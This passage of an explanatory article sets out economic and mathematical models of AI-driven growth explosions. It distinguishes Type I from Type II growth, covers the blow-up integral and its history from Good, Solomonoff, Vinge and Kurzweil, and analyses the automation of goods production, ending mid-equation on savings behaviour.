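# Type I and Type II growth explosions from artificial intelligence

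## Growth rates, automation and the origin of the two types

A growth explosion is a path on which an economy's growth rate rises without bound. Economists use the term for what might follow if artificial intelligence (AI) took over most or all human work, including research. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) distinguished two types. In a Type I growth explosion, the growth rate rises without bound over time, but output stays finite at every date. In a Type II growth explosion, the model's output becomes infinite at a finite date, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. The 2019 book chapter version of the paper kept both definitions, and other economists have since adopted the labels.

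Doubling times illustrate the difference between the two types. Suppose output takes 25 years to double, then 12.5, then 6.25, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before. These durations sum to 50 years, so output doubles infinitely many times within 50 years and grows without bound as the end of that period approaches. This is Type II growth, and the path in this example is a hyperbola, a curve with a vertical asymptote. Now suppose the doublings take 25 years, 12.5, 8.3 and 6.25, so that the nth takes 25/n years. These durations also shrink towards zero, but their sum eventually exceeds any number of years, so output stays finite on every date, as in Type I. The path is close to double-exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. Both series begin with the same two doubling times, so an observer with a few decades of data could not tell which one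 the economy was following. The two types differ in the equation behind the growth, and a test called the blow-up integral distinguishes them.

### Why growth has been steady

The growth rate is the percentage by which output rises in a year, and a constant growth rate means exponential growth. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, recounts that output per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year on average for 150 years, with the Great Depression as the only real interruption. At 2 percent, output per person doubles every 35 years and rises about twentyfold in 150 years. This steadiness is one of the "Kaldor facts", regularities that the economist Nicholas Kaldor identified in 1957 and growth theorists have tried to explain since. Another is that workers receive a roughly constant share of output. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in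 *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, point out that steady growth looks like a recent anomaly when viewed over a longer span. World growth sped up with the Industrial Revolution, and they see no reason to insist that it cannot speed up again.

Growth models start from two inputs, capital (machines, buildings, computers) and labour. People can accumulate capital by saving part of output and using it to build more. Labour has not accumulated this way since the late nineteenth century, when richer families began to have fewer children. This difference matters because capital has diminishing returns. In Davidson's illustration, if a factory keeps adding machines but no workers, the workers eventually have their hands full, and another machine adds very little. If 1 percent more capital raises output by a third of a percent, doubling the capital stock raises output by 26 percent. The next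 doubling takes twice as many new machines and raises output by another 26 percent. Because wear and tear rises in proportion to the capital stock while output rises more slowly, all saving eventually goes into replacing worn-out machines, and growth from capital alone stops.

Technology keeps growth going, and the models treat it as a stock of ideas. Economists call ideas nonrival because many people can use the same one at once. Every workshop in the world can follow the same design for a lathe, even though each lathe can be in only one workshop. Suppose a country doubles its machines and its workers. With the same ideas as before, it can build a second copy of every factory and double its output. If its ideas also become twice as productive, output quadruples. This is called increasing returns to scale, and it makes a growth explosion possible. It has not caused one in modern times because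 the number of people does not multiply when output does. Automation would replace people with capital, which does multiply with output.

### Tasks and the goods equation

To describe automation, Aghion and colleagues start from a model that the economist Joseph Zeira published in 1998. Production consists of many tasks, X1 to Xn, which combine by multiplication:

Y = A X1^a1 X2^a2 … Xn^an, with a1 + a2 + … + an = 1

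Here Y is output, A is the level of technology, and each exponent measures how much a task matters. Labour does a task, one unit of labour for one unit of the task, until someone invents a machine for it. From then on capital does it, again one for one. Take ten equally important tasks, each with an exponent of 0.1, of which machines do three. If the economy spreads its capital K evenly over those three and its labour L evenly over the other seven, then output is proportional to K^0.3 L^0.7. A machine for a fourth task changes this to K^0.4 L^0.6. The general form is the goods equation:

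Y = A^σ K^α L^(1-α)

The capital exponent in goods, α, is the percentage rise in output from 1 percent more capital. In the task model, it is also the share of goods tasks that machines do, and the labour exponent, 1-α, is the share that people do. The exponent σ is the percentage rise in output from a 1 percent improvement in technology, and most papers set it to 1. Economists call an equation that multiplies its inputs in this way Cobb-Douglas.

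Automation in this model gives capital more tasks rather than making machines better at the tasks they already do. It raises output only if the economy has more capital for each automated task than labour for each remaining one. Automation affects growth through saving. Better technology raises output, part of the extra output becomes new capital, and the new capital raises output again. With σ = 1 and technology improving at a steady rate g, output per person grows in the long run at g/(1-α). If g is 1.33 percent and α is one third, growth is the familiar 2 percent. If α rises to two thirds and g stays the same, growth is 4 percent.

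This model fits history badly. Machines have been taking over tasks since the spinning jenny, so the growth rate and capital's share of income should have climbed for two centuries, but both held roughly steady through most of the twentieth. In 2016, Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo proposed that inventors also create new tasks for people, perhaps about as fast as they automate old ones, which would leave α unchanged. Aghion and colleagues prefer to drop the assumption that tasks combine in the Cobb-Douglas way, and their alternative depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

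### How easily one input replaces another

The elasticity of substitution between two inputs is the percentage change in the ratio in which firms use them when their relative price changes by 1 percent. Cars and drivers have a low elasticity. A taxi firm with ten drivers gains almost nothing from an eleventh car, since nobody is free to drive it. If the firm could buy cars that drive themselves, an extra car would do the work of a car and a driver, and the elasticity would be high.

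A small calculation shows how much the elasticity of substitution matters. With equal weights on capital and labour, the standard formula is Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where the elasticity is 1/(1-ρ). Capital, labour and output all start at one unit, then capital increases 100-fold while labour stays fixed.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output after capital rises a hundredfold |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 |
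| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 10 |
| 2 | about 30 |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 50.5 |

In the first row, no amount of capital raises output to 2, because the scarce input sets a ceiling. An essential task that improves slowly can limit a whole economy in the same way, and economists call such a task a weak link. The ceiling disappears when the elasticity is 1 or higher. Cobb-Douglas, which has an elasticity of exactly 1, is convenient to work with but rather favourable to explosions, because an economy whose tasks are even slightly harder to substitute still faces a ceiling in the long run.

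Trammell and Korinek put the elasticity of substitution between today's capital and labour at no more than 1, so output depends on the scarcer input, labour, and on technology that makes labour more productive. They see the central question as whether and when AI will make capital a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth without it. Aghion and colleagues also consider an elasticity below 1 the natural assumption for research tasks. They argue that if it were above 1, research would not require researchers, and ordinary capital accumulation would be enough to cause an explosion without new automation.

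### The idea equation

Research needs an equation of its own, because automated research feeds back on itself in a way that automated shoemaking does not. New ideas per year come from capital K, human research labour S and the ideas that already exist:

dA/dt = K^ξ S^λ A^(1-β)

The capital exponent in research, ξ, is the percentage rise in new ideas from 1 percent more capital used in research. In the task model it is the share of research tasks that machines do. The exponent λ stands for the returns to research effort, the percentage rise in new ideas from 1 percent more of it. A value below 1 means that a doubled research effort yields less than twice the ideas, for instance because two teams make the same discovery. Where people and machines share the work, λ belongs to the people and ξ to the machines. Once capital replaces researchers entirely there is only one kind of effort left, and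 the equation shortens to dA/dt = K^λ A^(1-β). (Aghion and colleagues use other letters: their β is ξ here, and their φ is 1-β.)

The difficulty parameter β measures how fast new ideas get harder to find as technology advances. If β = 0, a constant research effort keeps technology growing at a constant percentage rate. If β = 1, the same effort adds the same absolute amount to technology each year, so the percentage growth rate falls. If β is above 1, the absolute amount added each year also falls.

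If people do all the research, so that ξ = 0, the growth rate of technology is S^λ/A^β. This rate stays constant only if S^λ grows as fast as A^β, which gives a growth rate of λn/β when the number of researchers grows at rate n. With λ = 1 and β = 2, for example, the number of researchers must rise by 4 percent a year to keep technology improving by 2 percent a year. Growth is then steady because a growing research workforce offsets the rising difficulty of research. Davidson finds the recent record consistent with this, since the number of researchers grew exponentially over about 80 years while growth in output per person stayed constant.

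Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, judge that models of this kind account reasonably well for both the acceleration of growth in the distant past and its steady rate in recent times. They caution that some economists see institutions such as property rights and courts as the deeper cause of growth, and that anyone who gives this view weight should be less confident that a larger research workforce, human or artificial, would set off a growth explosion.

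### Good, Solomonoff, Vinge and Kurzweil

The idea behind both types predates the equations. The British mathematician Good (1964), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, published in 1965, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of these activities, Good argued that such a machine could design a better one and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good gave no growth equation and did not specify whether improvement would become infinite by a fixed date or keep accelerating forever.

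Ray Solomonoff, one of the early researchers in AI, did write down equations. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, let c be the size of the computer science community, artificial members included, and x the computing power that a dollar buys. Steady spending at rate R enlarges the community by Rx a year. The community in turn improves x at a percentage rate proportional to c, with the constant k chosen so that the original human community doubles x every four years. Together these give

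dc/dt = k(c² - 1)/2 + R

The squared term makes c infinite at a finite date for any positive R, and spending changes only the date. If one year's spending, at the starting price, buys machines equal to the whole human community, c becomes infinite after about four and a half years. With a tenth of that spending it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth a little over 21. This is effectively a Type II growth explosion, but in researchers rather than output.

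In the notation of the idea equation, x corresponds to A and c to research capital, with λ = 1 and β = 0. Solomonoff thus assumed that making computing cheaper never gets harder, and called the continued exponential fall in its cost the critical part of the model. According to the essay, infinities of this sort usually mean that the equations are breaking down. Solomonoff considered infinity too high and settled for a community at least 100 times larger.

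The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularized the word "singularity", which he borrowed from a remark by John von Neumann. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge expected machines of greater than human intelligence between 2005 and 2030. They would create still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale", and people's existing models of the world would then fail. Aghion and colleagues say this appears to be a prediction of Type II. The shrinking intervals support this reading but do not prove it, because intervals can keep shrinking without converging on a date, as 25, 12.5 and 8.3 years do (25 divided by 1, 2, 3 and so on). Vinge mentioned no infinite quantity, and *The singularity as a phase transition* (Nagy, Farmer and Gonzales, 2011) concludes that he was not pursuing a mathematical singularity.

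The inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecast is easier to classify, as Type I. In "The Six Epochs", the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he writes that growth rates before mid-century will be "still finite but so extreme" that they seem to tear history apart, and that many technologies follow "double" exponential growth. In the epilogue, he rules out infinite levels of computation, memory or anything else measurable. His date of 2045 therefore marks the start of faster growth, not a point at which any quantity becomes infinite. As Nagy and colleagues note, an appendix to the book does derive formulas that could produce hyperbolic growth, but Kurzweil set them aside because infinite knowledge seemed hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy.

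Nagy and colleagues think that this dismissal rests on a misunderstanding. They interpret a finite-time singularity as a date by which some other process must have taken over and the model must have stopped applying. Their example is a hyperbola that Heinz von Foerster and two co-authors fitted to world population in 1960, which reaches infinity on 13 November 2026. That date has now passed, and population had left the curve decades earlier, mostly because people had fewer children. Read this way, a Type II result is still informative because it gives a latest date for the change of regime, though it doesn't give the level that output reaches before then.

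### "Explosive growth" as a threshold

A third usage causes a good deal of confusion. Davidson defines explosive growth as growth in gross world product of more than 30 percent a year, about ten times the present pace. At that rate, the world economy would double every two or three years instead of every 20 to 30, according to Davidson (2021), *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*. Erdil and Besiroglu use a stricter definition, which requires world output to exceed 130 percent of its highest level in any earlier year, so that a quick recovery from a disaster does not count.

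The threshold concerns the size of the growth rate, while the two types concern how that rate changes over time. Erdil and Besiroglu give a model in which technology never improves, but savers can invest in AI workers as well as in ordinary capital, so the economy can build more of every input. They estimate that an AI system able to do one person's work would cost about 15,000 dollars. At that price, a saving rate of 20 percent is enough for growth of 30 percent a year. The growth rate then stays constant, so growth is explosive by the threshold but is neither Type I nor Type II.

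The reverse can happen too. An economy whose growth rate starts at 2 percent and rises by a hundredth of its value each year is on a Type I path, but it needs about 270 years to reach 30 percent. An earlier version of Trammell and Korinek's *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, written for readers outside economics, distinguishes these cases by listing four possible effects of AI on growth: a lower growth rate, a permanently higher one, a Type I explosion and a Type II explosion. The model with the AI workers is a case of a permanently higher growth rate. The threshold has one clear advantage for forecasters, since statistical offices can observe growth of 30 percent, while no finite run of data can show that a growth rate has no upper bound.

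## The mathematical test that separates the two types

Whether technology reaches infinity by some date depends on how its speed of growth responds to its own level. The simplest equation for this response is a power law:

dA/dt = kA^(1+p)

Here k is a positive constant and p measures the strength of the feedback. If A is 1 percent higher, the amount added to it each year is about 1+p percent higher. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the growth rate, g = kA^p, so growth speeds up as technology advances if p is positive and slows down if p is negative.

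The idea equation takes this form in two simple cases. If a fixed number of people do all the research, p equals -β, which is negative as long as ideas get harder to find. If research effort rises in proportion to A, as it might when A is the efficiency of the software that does the research, p equals λ-β and can be positive.

### Solving the power law

The equation becomes easy if one follows A^(-p) instead of A. This quantity changes by the same amount, -pk, every year, so it moves along a straight line. Converting the line back into A gives

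A(t) = A0 (1 - p g0 t)^(-1/p)

where A0 is today's level of technology and g0 is today's growth rate. The growth rate at time t is g0/(1 - p g0 t).

Suppose growth starts at 2 percent a year. With p = -0.5, the expression in brackets is 1 + 0.01t, and A is proportional to its square. Over a century, technology quadruples and its growth rate halves to 1 percent. A keeps rising forever, but its growth rate falls towards zero. With p = 0, the formula is undefined, but the original equation becomes dA/dt = kA, which gives exponential growth and a 7.4-fold rise in a century. With p = 0.5, the expression in brackets is 1 - 0.01t, and A is proportional to one over its square. The expression reaches zero in year 100, so A goes to infinity as that year approaches.

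For any positive p the same thing happens at the blow-up date

t* = 1/(p g0)

so every power law with a positive p is Type II. Each doubling takes 2^(-p) times as long as the one before. The series of doubling times that halve from 25 years to 12.5 and so on is the case p = 1, and the formula gives its end date as 1/0.02, or 50 years.

The growth rate in this formula is the rate at this instant, which can differ noticeably from the average over a doubling. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, give an example for AI software with p = 0.39. If software starts at a growth rate that, held constant, would double it every 4.5 months, blow-up comes after 16.65 months. If the first doubling actually takes 4.5 months, blow-up comes after 19 months, because growth speeds up during the doubling and so must have started at a lower rate. They offer both numbers as illustrations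 of the mathematics, not as forecasts.

Type II growth can still take centuries or longer to blow up. At 2 percent growth, the blow-up date is 500 years away if p = 0.1 and 5,000 years away if p = 0.01. Li and colleagues show that if p is uncertain and could be just above zero, the average waiting time is infinite, even counting only the cases in which blow-up is certain. With one plausible spread of p values for AI software, the median wait is about 17 months, with a 15 percent chance of more than five years and a 7 percent chance of more than ten.

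### The blow-up integral

A power law is only one possible form of feedback. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from the more general equation

dA/dt = f(A)

where f can be any function that stays positive, so that A never gets stuck. Growth is then faster than exponential if the growth rate, f(A)/A, goes to infinity as A does.

A growth rate that keeps rising is not enough for a Type I or Type II explosion. For example, if A starts at 1 and grows at 2 × (2 - 1/A) percent, its growth rate starts at 2 percent and rises forever but never reaches 4 percent, so it is neither type. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) would call this "self-sustaining acceleration", which requires only that the growth rate be higher when technology is more advanced, with outside inputs held fixed. The paper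 uses "intelligence explosion" only for AI capabilities that become infinite in finite time.

To find out whether A becomes infinite in finite time, one adds up the time that the climb takes. At level A, technology rises by f(A) units a year, so a small step dA takes dA/f(A) years. The whole climb from today's level to infinity takes

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A0 to infinity

This is the blow-up integral. If it is finite, growth is Type II and the integral is the blow-up date. If it is infinite, A eventually passes every level but is finite on every date. *A generalization of Osgood's test and a comparison criterion for integral equations* (2010) explains that mathematicians call this Osgood's test, after its author. *Criteria for memory-induced blow-up in distributed delay differential equations* (2026) states the test as a necessary and sufficient condition, provided that f is positive and reasonably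 smooth. For the power law, the integral is 1/(p g0), as before.

Because the integral runs to infinity, no finite stretch of it determines whether growth is Type I or Type II. If growth on the path with p = 0.5 drops to 1 percent a year while technology climbs from 4 to 16 times its starting level, that stretch takes 139 years instead of 25. The blow-up date moves from year 100 to about year 214, but growth is still Type II. If the growth rate on the original path instead levelled off at 100 percent a year, technology would follow the hyperbola until year 98 and a steep exponential afterwards. The integral would then be infinite, making growth Type I. Li and colleagues likewise write that the singularity "is a property of the idealised power law". Ord concludes that measuring strong feedback over some range of A is only limited evidence for an explosion.

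Random events affect the date more than the type, at least if they are all improvements. In Li and colleagues' model, improvements of equal size arrive at random moments, and more often as A rises. A is certain to become infinite if the corresponding smooth equation blows up, and never does otherwise. If each improvement doubles A in their software example, the blow-up takes 19 months on average, and the middle 90 percent of cases fall between about 10 and 32 months. Setbacks have a larger effect. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, simulated hyperbolic growth with shocks that could also reduce A, and in some runs there was no blow-up within the 200 periods covered.

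### Growth laws between exponential and hyperbolic

Within the family of power laws, any growth faster than exponential is Type II. Ord argues that this is an accident of the family, and that it hides the cases in between. The main example is

dA/dt = kA log A

where log is the natural logarithm. The growth rate is k log A, which has no upper limit. It is also the speed at which log A rises, since the growth rate of any quantity is the speed at which its logarithm rises. So log A grows at the constant rate k, which makes it exponential, and A itself is double-exponential. The blow-up integral is infinite, because it increases with log log A, which rises very slowly but without limit. This is Type I growth.

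Slightly stronger feedback makes the explosion Type II. Suppose dA/dt = kA (log A)^(1+ε), where ε is any positive number. Then d(log A)/dt = k (log A)^(1+ε), which is a power law with log A in place of A and ε in place of p. Both log A and A therefore reach infinity at the same finite date.

Doubling times show the same thing. Under A log A, the nth doubling takes roughly 1/n as long as the first, like the series of 25/n years, whose sum grows without limit. With the extra ε, the nth doubling takes roughly 1/n^(1+ε) as long, and the sum is finite.

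Some Type I growth laws are closer to the border than A log A. Multiplying A log A by log log A gives triple-exponential growth, and multiplying again by log log log A gives quadruple-exponential growth. Raising the last factor to any power above 1 makes the growth Type II. Kendiukhov, who had also found that A log A avoids a singularity, regrets that no boundary function separates the two groups. The table lists some of the growth laws Ord classifies, along with their older labels.

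| dA/dt is proportional to | Path of A over time | Growth explosion |
|---|---|---|
| a constant | straight line | neither type |
| √A | square of time | neither type |
| A | exponential | neither type |
| A log A | double exponential | Type I |
| A log A log log A | triple exponential | Type I |
| A (log A)^2 | exponential of 1/(t* - t) | Type II |
| A^2 | hyperbola, 1/(t* - t) | Type II |
| e^A | -log(t* - t) | Type II |

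Two of the Type II laws are not hyperbolic. A (log A)^2 eventually produces faster growth than any hyperbola, but spreads that growth over more of the time before blow-up. With e^A, almost all of the growth comes at the last moment. If A starts at zero, it reaches only 4.6 when 1 percent of the time is left and 13.8 when a millionth is left, before becoming infinite at blow-up.

Type I also includes growth much slower than a double exponential. Ord gives the example of a capability measure that grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after. If the pattern continues, the growth rate has no upper limit, so this is Type I, but the logarithm of the measure rises only with the square of time. Readers of the economic literature might mistake this for hyperbolic growth.

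### Is Type I a knife-edge case?

Ord calls faster-than-exponential growth without a vertical asymptote an important and neglected class. Aghion and colleagues had already defined this class as Type I in 2017. Ord's new point is that models of AI improving AI that reduce to a single power law cannot produce Type I growth at any value of p. When such a model yields Type II growth, the choice of equation has ruled out Type I in advance.

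Ord argues that the excluded cases can be dismissed as unlikely only if one takes the power law as given and draws p at random. On that assumption, exponential growth is what economists call a knife-edge case, because it requires p to be exactly zero, and A log A seems to need even more luck. The cases are more likely for someone who is unsure of the form of f and gives A log A some chance of being right. Ord also suggests how that form might arise. If A is the number of AI researchers, and each one's contribution is proportional to log A because they learn a little from one another, then total progress is proportional to A log A. Ord concedes that these cases still occupy a narrow zone, and that ideas becoming harder to find could easily push growth out of it.

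How much this concession matters depends on the size of the effect. If rising difficulty turns A log A into A^(1-c) log A, the growth rate rises until log A reaches 1/c and then falls towards zero. With c = 0.5, the turning point comes when A is about 7, so the acceleration ends early. It comes at about 22,000 with c = 0.1 and at about 10^43 with c = 0.01. In the last case, growth is still neither type in the strict sense, but no real economy would reach the turning point.

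A better reason to take Type I seriously is that it appears in a standard growth model without anyone assuming a logarithm. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which machines do all the work of producing goods and technology improves at a steady rate g. Output is then AK, and if the economy invests a share s of it and machines do not wear out, capital grows at the rate sA. Since A rises exponentially, the growth rate of capital does too. Written in terms of capital alone, the equation is

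dK/dt = K (s A0 + g log(K/K0))

which is the A log A law with an added constant. The logarithm comes from combining two growing quantities, one of which grows at a steady rate whatever the other does. So the knife-edge objection works against Type I in models where one quantity feeds back on itself through a power law, but not in models like this one. Delays in the feedback loop, which Ord considers the more important reason to expect Type I, also fall outside the objection.

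### Two paths that start at 2 percent

Suppose two economies both start with technology growing at 2 percent a year. The first is on a Type I path, and its growth rate rises by 2 percent a year. In the second, technology follows the power law with p = 0.5, so it blows up in year 100. The table shows each economy's growth rate and its level of technology as a multiple of the starting level, with continuous compounding.

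| Year | Type I growth rate | Type II growth rate | Type I level | Type II level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 5.4% | 4% | 5.6 | 4 |
| 80 | 9.9% | 10% | 52 | 25 |
| 90 | 12% | 20% | 156 | 100 |
| 99 | 14.5% | 200% | about 510 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 14.8% | infinite | about 600 | infinite |

For most of the century the Type II economy is behind. Its growth rate does not overtake the other until about year 80, and its level of technology not until year 93 or 94. It falls behind because its growth rate rises more slowly at first. On the Type I path, the growth rate always grows at 2 percent a year. On a power-law path, the growth rate grows at p times its own current value, which here is initially 0.5 × 2 percent, or 1 percent a year. This reaches 2 percent a year only when technology is growing at 4 percent, in year 50. From then on the Type II growth rate catches up quickly,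 because each rise makes the next one faster.

The slow start comes from the numbers in this example, not from Type II growth in general. With p = 1, the two growth rates would initially rise equally fast, and the Type II path would be ahead from the first year. With p = 0.5, technology growth passes 30 percent a year in year 93 on the Type II path and in year 135 on the Type I path. An observer in year 50 who assumed that the faster-growing economy was heading for a singularity would be wrong.

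### What an infinity in a model means

As Nagy and colleagues argued, a blow-up date is a date by which the model must have stopped applying, not a forecast of infinite output. Ord is not sure that anyone who works on these models disagrees.

Suppose the equation fails because some limit stops technology at 100 times its present level. On the Type II path in the table, technology reaches that limit in year 90. It would reach a limit of 10,000 times the present level in year 99, and a limit of a million times in the last weeks before year 100. Uncertainty about the limit by a factor of 10,000 therefore makes the date uncertain by only about ten years. With steady growth of 2 percent, technology would reach the same three limits after 230, 461 and 691 years. Ord also thinks that a hyperbola can be a successful model even if it fits only for a short time, because it may cover a very large range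 of capabilities in that time.

The shape of the curve after the failure depends on the kind of limit. According to Ord, a limit on A would flatten the curve, a limit on the yearly increase in A would make it a straight line, and a limit on the growth rate would make it an exponential.

Some measures can harmlessly become infinite. Engineers measure reliability by the average time between failures. If a machine stops failing, this time becomes infinite, but the share of tasks it completes correctly has only risen to 100 percent. Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, a term from physics for a singularity that comes from the choice of measure. Ord considers the "time horizon" used by the evaluation group METR, the length of task that an AI system can complete half the time, to be roughly this kind of measure. It could become infinite while the system still lacked important abilities.

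Other changes of measure leave a singularity in place. If A becomes infinite on some date, so does log A, so both show Type II growth. Type I growth is less robust, because the logarithm of a double exponential is an ordinary exponential. The choice of scale therefore matters a good deal for measures of AI capability, which have no natural unit, but less for output, which counts goods and services. In the goods equation, output rises in proportion to A^σ, so an infinite A would mean infinitely many goods, a problem that changing the measure would not remove.

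## Automating the production of goods only

If machines did every task in goods production while people still did all the research, the result would be a Type I growth explosion, provided that technology kept improving. This is the first growth explosion that Aghion and colleagues analyze. It requires machines that can do all the work of making more machines, but it does not require artificial researchers or machines cleverer than people.

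### How Y = AK removes diminishing returns

The capital stock changes for two reasons. People save a share s of output and turn it into new capital, and a share d of the existing capital wears out each year:

dK/dt = sY - dK

Dividing by K gives the growth rate of capital, sY/K - d, so what matters is output per unit of capital. From the goods equation with σ = 1, this is

Y/K = A (L/K)^(1-α)

As long as people do some of the tasks, 1-α is positive, and Y/K falls when capital piles up around a fixed number of workers. With α = 1/3, eight times as much capital cuts Y/K to a quarter of its former level. With α = 0.9, the same increase cuts it by only 19 percent. When machines take over the last task, α becomes 1, labour drops out, and the equation shortens to

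Y = AK

Output per unit of capital is now A, however much capital there is, because an extra machine no longer needs a worker to be productive. Trammell and Korinek interpret A in this case as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. People can still work, but what they add to output stays roughly fixed while AK keeps growing, so their share of output falls towards zero.

If A is fixed, capital and output both grow at the rate sA - d. For example, if people save a quarter of output (s), a machine produces a third of its own value each year (A) and 5 percent of capital wears out each year (d), growth is 3.3 percent a year. Growth with a fixed A would have died out before full automation, but now it continues forever. Because its rate is constant, it is neither type of explosion.

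Full automation can happen without a sudden breakthrough. In a model by Trammell and Korinek, a robot able to replace a worker already exists but is too expensive to be worth buying until wages rise enough. With α = 1/3, this happens once capital per worker exceeds half the price of a robot, so a million-dollar robot becomes profitable when capital per worker passes 500,000 dollars.

Full automation is also unnecessary if capital substitutes easily enough for labour. In the earlier example with an elasticity of substitution of 2, another unit of capital always adds at least a quarter of a unit of output, even with labour fixed. Such an economy behaves like Y = AK in the long run.

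### Growth when technology improves

If technology improves at the rate g, the growth rate of output is the sum of the growth rates of A and K:

growth rate of Y = g + sA - d

Each improvement in technology gets more output from the existing machines and also lets machines reproduce faster from then on. The second contribution to growth, sA, increases without bound.

The table continues the example with g = 2 percent, so A doubles every 35 years. For comparison, the last column shows an economy in which people still do 5 percent of the tasks (α = 0.95). It has the same saving, depreciation and technological progress, and starts with the same output per unit of capital.

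| Year | Technology, relative to the start | Growth if machines do all tasks | Growth if machines do 95 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5.3% | 5.2% |
| 35 | 2 | 13.7% | 11.4% |
| 69 | 4 | 30.3% | 19.5% |
| 104 | 8 | 63.7% | 27.3% |
| Long run | no limit | no limit | 40% |

In the economy without human tasks, output rises 23-fold in the first 35 years and more than 30,000-fold in 69 years, but it remains finite on every date. Technology speeds up the accumulation of capital, but capital does not affect technology, which keeps growing at 2 percent a year. The level of technology, A, is therefore finite on every date, and so is the growth rate of output.

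In the other economy, growth levels off at g/(1-α), or 40 percent. The small share of tasks that people keep prevents an explosion, although the two economies look much alike for the first few decades. A fixed input such as land would have the same effect.

The example also assumes that inventors improve machines. Trammell and Korinek point out that inventors now have more reason to make workers productive, because labour is the scarce input. If technology kept improving only the workers, A would stay fixed in Y = AK and growth would stay constant. They expect the incentive to reverse after automation, when improving machines becomes more profitable.

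### When a fixed number of people do the research

Steady technological progress of 2 percent a year is a generous assumption if people do all the research, because sustaining it requires a growing number of researchers as long as ideas get harder to find. With a constant number, technology follows the power law with p = -β, so in the long run it rises in proportion to time to the power 1/β instead of exponentially. Starting from growth of 2 percent a year, technology takes 50 years to double and 150 years to quadruple if β = 1, or 117 years to double and 1,050 years to quadruple if β = 3. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that λ/β is about one third, which means β = 3 if λ = 1.

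Because A still rises without limit, so does sA, and growth is still Type I, though much slower than double-exponential growth. With β = 1, the growth rate of output eventually rises linearly, as in Ord's example of 10, 20 and 30 percent in successive months. With β = 3, it rises roughly with the cube root of time. Output growth comes close to 30 percent a year when technology has quadrupled, which takes 69 years with steady progress but 1,050 years with β = 3. In the second case, growth rises from 5 to about 11 percent in the first century. Anyone living through it would probably describe it as a permanently higher growth rate rather than an explosion.

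Workers who lose their jobs to machines could move into research and speed up technological progress. If the number of researchers rose tenfold and then stayed there, with λ = 1, technology would pass through the same levels ten times as fast and quadruple in 105 years, but it would still grow as a power of time. It would follow a different kind of path only if research also used capital, which multiplies in this economy and could then make growth Type II.

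### Automating only capital goods

What drives these results is that machines make machines. They need not make everything that people consume. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which capital alone produces new capital, while consumer goods still require labour. A share s of the capital stock builds more capital, and the rest works alongside people to produce consumption C:

dK/dt = sAK - dK

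C = ((1-s)K)^α L^(1-α)

Capital grows at sA - d, as before, and consumption grows at α times that rate. With α = 1/3 and the earlier numbers, consumption initially grows by 1.1 percent a year. When A has quadrupled, capital grows by 28 percent a year and consumption by 9.4 percent. If A keeps improving, both growth rates rise without bound, so consumption follows a Type I path. Workers keep a constant share of the income from consumer goods, which is two thirds in this example.

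Trammell and Korinek treat this combination as technically possible but set it aside because it depends on the Cobb-Douglas form of the second equation. If capital and labour were even slightly harder to substitute for each other in making consumer goods, labour would limit output. Capital could then explode while consumption grew only as fast as technology made workers more productive.

Ray and Mookherjee (2021), in *Growth, automation, and the long-run share of labor*, examine the conditions under which machines can reproduce themselves. In their model, people or robots carry out tasks, and firms combine these tasks with ordinary machines to make everything, including more robots. The crucial requirement, which Ray and Mookherjee call the self-replication condition, is that robots, given as many ordinary machines as they can use, produce more robot services than they use up.

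In one example, the elasticity of substitution between machines and tasks in the robot industry is one half. Even with unlimited machines, one unit of task work then yields at most two units of robot services. A robot that does 60 percent as much as a person can therefore produce up to 1.2 units for each unit used, and the condition holds. A robot that does 40 percent as much can produce at most 0.8 units, so robots never replace people and growth stops in the long run. If the elasticity is 1 or higher, output has no such ceiling and the condition always holds.

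When robots can replicate themselves and some households are patient enough savers, income per person grows without limit even though technology never improves. Ray and Mookherjee show that this still holds if some consumer goods, such as live music and hand-made pottery, always require human labor. These goods become ever more expensive relative to other goods, but they do not stop growth, because no capital good depends on them.

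Ray and Mookherjee (2019) called the requirement the "singularity condition" in an earlier draft, *Growth, Automation and the Long Run Share of Labor*, but that name could be confused with a Type II explosion. With technology fixed, income under this condition can eventually pass any level, but it cannot pass every level by a fixed date. The older version of Trammell and Korinek generally avoids the word "singularity" because it has several meanings in the literature.

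### Would people keep saving?

The growth rate g + sA - d depends on the saving rate s as much as on technology. If s fell as fast as A rose, sA would stay constant and there would be no explosion. In the example, this would require the saving rate to fall from 25 percent to 12.5 percent by year 35 and to about 6 percent by year 69. People who are many times richer than their parents might well choose to spend more of their income.

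Automation could also change the saving rate. Trammell and Korinek note that people who live mainly on wages currently save less than people who live mainly on capital, so a shift of income towards capital would raise it. Some economists get the opposite result by assuming that impatient retirees own most of the capital.

Their main reply concerns the return on saving. As machines improve, a dollar that someone invests today buys more and more future consumption. A saver who has planned well cannot gain by moving a dollar from one date to another. The satisfaction from spending it now must equal the satisfaction from spending its proceeds later, with a discount for impatience. Suppose that an extra dollar becomes θ percent less valuable to people when their consumption rises by 1 percent. The saver's optimality condition, which economists call the Euler equation, is then

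growth rate of consumption = (r - δ)/θ

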